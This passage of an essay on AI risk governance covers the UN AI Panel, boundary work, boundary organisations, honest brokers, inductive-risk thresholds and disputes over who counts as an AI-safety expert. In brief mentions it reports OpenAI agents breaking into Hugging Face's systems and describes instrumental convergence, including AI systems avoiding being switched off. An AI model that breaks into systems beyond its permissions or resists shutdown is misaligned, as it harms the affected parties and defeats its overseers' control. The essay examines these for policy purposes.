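Researchers could instead look for cases where people who had no part in the report used its risk categories or its phrase "evidence dilemma" in laws or regulatory decisions. The first full edition is less than two years old, so a lack of such cases wouldn't yet mean much. The 1.5°C report's numbers took three years to appear in a UN decision, even though governments had asked for that report.

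### A global framework within a year

The UN AI Panel has had even less time. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants governments to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier systems, which would be a large step towards shared risk assessment norms.

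A day earlier, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The UN's own news story, republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reports a weaker request, that they "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

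Guterres's speeches are not yet evidence that governments have taken up the Panel's work. He proposed the Panel's members, so he has reason to promote it, and he leaves office at the end of December. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017, but leaders can mention AI without having read the Panel's report. The United States also voted against appointing the Panel's members.

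The proposed framework also has no legal means of enforcement so far. President Macron suggested one in a video message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the conditions of sale to give buyers the power to cut off a model in an emergency. Neither idea depends on persuading Washington, but a small country could enforce either one only if AI companies wanted its customers enough to agree, or if many countries made the same demand together.

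## Is the line between independent science and interested advice real?

Guterres wants a framework that would rely on independent evaluation of advanced models, so somebody would have to decide who is independent. Rules about money, membership and access are based on the assumption that a panel with no outside interests would give purely scientific advice. Many sociologists and philosophers of science doubt this, because judging a risk involves choices that evidence can't settle.

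### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science when they want something from the public. He used the term "boundary work" for the way they credit science with qualities that set it apart from a rival activity, and so gain authority, exclude competitors or keep control of their research.

His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observable facts when his rival was the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when his rivals were engineers, whom many Britons credited with the country's technical progress. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar switch in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict research that might help the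 Soviet military. The panel argued that university research was too basic to be an important source of weapons technology, but also that American technology depended on it and that it needed more money.

Gieryn doesn't accuse any of the speakers of bad faith. Science is both pure and useful, and each speaker chose the description that helped. An AI professor could likewise honestly tell a funder that her work will make models safer and an export-control official that it is only basic mathematics.

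Scientists also use boundary work against one another. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, George Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, as a science. Anatomists answered that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain. Combe replied that the specialists had already declared their contempt for phrenology, and he invited the public to check it. The anatomists won, and Combe never got the university chair he wanted. The anatomists had jobs and reputations to protect, but they were also right about the skull, so a boundary can be in the right place even if it serves somebody's interests.

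### Advice as negotiated judgement

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, applied this idea to government advisers in her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. The title refers to scientific advisory committees, which she considered a further branch of government. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she sums up the argument that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy, which nobody fixes in advance. Calling a judgement "science" gives scientists authority over it, while calling it "policy" gives that authority to officials.

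*Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes how this worked for chemicals that might cause cancer. In the 1970s, American agencies had to regulate these chemicals before anyone had measured the harm to people. The agencies assumed that no dose was safe, that they could estimate the risk at low doses by drawing a straight line down from high ones, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animals. These cautious assumptions suited laws that required the agencies to prevent harm. Industry called the assumptions unscientific and demanded peer review by impartial experts. Almost everyone supported peer review in principle, but they disagreed about who should review what. Jasanoff found that participants were most satisfied when advisory committees let them negotiate technical questions and values together, and when the advisers stayed answerable to the people affected.

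The language of pure science can also hide a struggle over who is in charge. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside experts' reviews of the science behind major regulations. It presented this as quality control, but the plan would have moved ultimate control of the reviews from the agencies to the White House. The first version also treated scientists funded by regulators as potentially conflicted, but not those funded by companies. About two-thirds of the 187 written comments were critical. The office dropped the one-sided rule and gave agencies more freedom, but it kept the assumption that peer review makes regulatory science objective. It cited Jasanoff's work in support, although she had argued that such reviews are partly political.

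Jasanoff thinks governments usually check only part of what makes advice legitimate. Americans argue about whether the science is sound, British officials rely on the judgement of respected individuals, and German officials rely on committees that represent every relevant viewpoint. The International AI Safety Report similarly relies on one eminent chair, and the UN AI Panel on members from many countries. Britain's experience with mad cow disease, when a small group of well-meaning experts misjudged a complicated risk, is a warning against relying too heavily on individuals.

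### Boundary organisations and honest brokers

If nobody can fully separate science from politics, one option is to create a body that answers to both. The political scientist David Guston calls these bodies boundary organisations. According to *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), they help produce things that both sides can use, such as a computer model. They involve scientists and policymakers, often with professional go-betweens like those in the Nebraska water case, and are separately accountable to each side.

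The most useful example for AI is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry didn't trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. They agreed to pay equal shares, about $3 million each, for an institute that would do the research for both. The two sponsors approve the members of its board, which then works independently. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee selects the research and another reviews it, and the institute publishes the reviewers' criticism with the results.

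The institute has also handled data that researchers couldn't make public. Industry groups wanted the raw data behind a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. A team chosen by the institute reanalysed the data instead, and in 2000 it largely confirmed the findings. A similar institute for AI could examine a company's test transcripts without publishing instructions for an attack. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a board that the government had also approved would choose the testers, whereas under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor.

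A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness, weaknesses that would matter more in AI. Answering to two sides also doesn't guarantee survival. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, answered to both Democrats and Republicans and had a reputation for neutrality, but a new Republican Congress closed it in 1995, mainly to show that it was cutting spending. Guston and colleagues looked for plausible examples and didn't test whether boundary organisations work better than other bodies. A boundary organisation for frontier AI would also have to satisfy rival companies and rival states, not just two sponsors.

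Roger Pielke Jr. would instead limit what advisers do. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles:

- The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask.
- The issue advocate argues for fewer options, often just one.
- The honest broker clarifies or adds to the options and leaves the choice to others, much as a travel website lists flights.

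Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if science required it, and he has accused the IPCC of this, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*. He thinks honest brokering is a job for committees, since one person rarely knows all the options.

An honest broker assessing Astra might have compared releasing it to everyone, releasing it only to vetted security firms, and waiting until browser makers had fixed the flaws it could find. But a panel that only lists options can't set a threshold, because a threshold rules some of them out. By Pielke's definition, honest brokers can advise the people who set frontier AI norms but can't set the norms themselves.

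In a 2008 American Scientist review of Roger Pielke Jr.'s The Honest Broker, Jasanoff argued that advisers sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choices. In 1984 a British commission recommended allowing research on human embryos up to 14 days old and banning it after that, which gave a country with deep moral disagreements a rule it could accept. She would rather advisers act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and disclose the limits of what they know. Even a list of options depends on who writes it. The five scientists whom the US energy secretary picked to assess the climate, for example, could also say they were widening the debate.

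### How sure is sure enough?

A philosophical argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about scientists' motives. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

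Suppose a panel has to decide whether to restrict a model that has a probability p of causing serious harm. Restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) causes a loss F, which can be large. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US export-control directive made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Allowing a harmful model (a missed harm) causes a loss M. If we assume that a restriction prevents the harm and that a correct decision causes no loss, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F from restricting and p × M from allowing. Restricting therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/(F + M).

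Now take two honest experts who have studied the same evidence and agree that p is 0.05:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed harm (M) | 9 | 49 |
| Threshold, F/(F + M) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost of restricting | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of allowing | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| Cheaper choice | Allow | Restrict |

The two experts disagree about how much worse a missed harm would be than a needless restriction, though neither has misread the evidence or taken a company's money.

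An obvious reply is that experts should report the probability and let elected officials decide. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports p = 0.05 has accepted the hypothesis that p is 0.05, so the problem comes back. This isn't very convincing, since the scientist can give a rough estimate, with a range, without treating it as established. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but thinks his conclusion holds for policy advisers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. For example, an IPCC author who puts a probability between 60% and 75% has to decide whether it meets the 66% threshold for "likely".

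Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues more convincingly that values affect the research long before anyone calculates p. Scientists who test a chemical on animals have to choose how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and only a better experiment, such as a larger one, reduces both errors. Scientists also have to interpret unclear data. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who most fears missing a carcinogen has a reason to count the doubtful cases as tumours.

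AI testers face the same kind of choice. Suppose a model attacks a simulated network 20 times and breaks in once, after a setup error gave it a password. The success rate is 5% if the testers count that run and zero if they discard it. A minister who sees only the final percentage doesn't know that the testers made this choice, so she can't apply her own values to it.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

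In its 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Each side can claim to be more scientific. People who study present harms can point to existing systems and actual victims, while those who study catastrophic risks can say that preventing a catastrophe means acting before there are victims.

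The two groups also disagree about who is qualified to judge, much as Edinburgh's anatomists and phrenologists did. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and reported in 2025 that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least worried about safety were the least familiar with such concepts. A safety researcher might conclude that the sceptics haven't read the research, but a sceptic might reply that people learn this vocabulary because they are already worried.

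Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues developed the sociological critique in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, have formed one community, and that its recruiting and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. They examined the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might find the field through a careers charity, join its forums, win a prize and then get a grant, with the same few donors funding several of these steps. She might then take the community's assumptions into a company, a university or a government.

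If they are right, a panel could recruit 20 people from 20 institutions and still get a single outlook. Before its first meeting, it would also have a view of which harms matter. Tucker and colleagues made a narrower version of this complaint about the UN AI Panel's priorities.

One of the community's replies is that some of the best-known people who warn of catastrophe came from outside it. Hinton and Bengio had long careers in machine learning before they began to speak out in 2023. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects their warnings, so eminence doesn't settle who is right.

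A second reply is that the worry is widespread among AI researchers. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median answer to one question about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5%. However, only about 15% of those invited took part, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, belongs to the community in question.

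Critics also say talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but it doesn't show whether funders or expert panels are distracted.

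The most important reply is that we can't judge whether a belief is true by its origins. Shared donors and forums may explain why so many people came to fear that AI agents would pursue goals of their own. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, anyone could weigh that evidence, regardless of who had funded the earlier warnings. The incident also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones.

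Researchers who study present harms also have their own conferences, foundations and assumptions. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The critique is therefore a better argument for putting both groups on a panel than for excluding one.

### Neutral judges or accountable ones?

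Some critics blame scholars like Gieryn and Jasanoff for encouraging the idea that all claims are merely political. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff rejects that blame as unfair to the field. Even if every judge has values, some judges are more biased than others. Douglas gives one way to tell them apart. A scientist's values can help her decide how much evidence to demand, but they can't count as evidence. A professor who fears cyberattacks may ask for very strong proof that a model is safe, but she may not report a break-in that never happened.

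The threshold formula also shows why company staff are a special case. Suppose everyone agrees that society loses 1 from a false alarm and 49 from a missed harm, so the threshold should be 0.02. A company that restricts its own model loses the sales, but if it releases the model and criminals misuse it, most of the victims are outside the company. If the company bears the whole loss from a false alarm and a tenth of the loss from a missed harm, its own losses are 1 and 4.9, and the threshold that suits it is about 0.17.

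An outside professor has values too, but she doesn't have that reason to prefer 0.17. The line between independent and interested advice is real in this sense, but it depends on what each person stands to lose from each kind of mistake, not on whether they are a scientist. A professor with shares in the company has much the same incentive as its staff. One who has spent years predicting disaster may lean the other way to protect her reputation.

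The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities rather than individuals. People don't notice all of their own assumptions, but others who don't share them can point them out. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino says this requires recognised places for criticism, shared standards, equal intellectual authority among qualified members, and a community willing to change its views in response. Chesterman and Loy similarly say that academic authority rests on collective practices, such as peer review and open methods, not only on credentials. The IPCC's published comments and replies meet much of this standard, but a panel that relied on companies' private evidence would fall short.

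Open criticism also doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find out why they disagreed, but neither group moved much towards the other. So experts can also differ enormously about p, before they consider values. Criticism may still have been worthwhile, because it identified events that would change the participants' minds, but a panel with a deadline can't wait for all those events.

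Rudner proposed that scientists be precise about the value judgements they make. In the threshold example, a panel could go further and avoid choosing the values. It could report that, if p is 0.05, restriction is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed harm would be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.02 to 0.10, that figure would range from 49 at the lowest p to 9 at the highest. Ministers would then decide how much worse a missed harm would be and defend that judgement to voters.

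This keeps the panel neutral about the final decision, but not about the many smaller ones that produced p. Ministers can't decide whether each doubtful test run should count, so panel members have to. The best substitute for neutrality in those decisions is accountability. The panel could publish the choices that mattered most, show how the result would change under the alternatives, and name the members who disagreed. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN AI Panel for similar disclosures, including how much agreement it counts as consensus.

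Jasanoff wants experts to answer to the public as well as to other specialists, because they make judgements on the public's behalf. That is reasonable if it means explaining those judgements and responding to objections. If it meant letting the public's representatives edit the findings, an AI panel's reports could lose inconvenient sentences, as the IPCC's summaries have.
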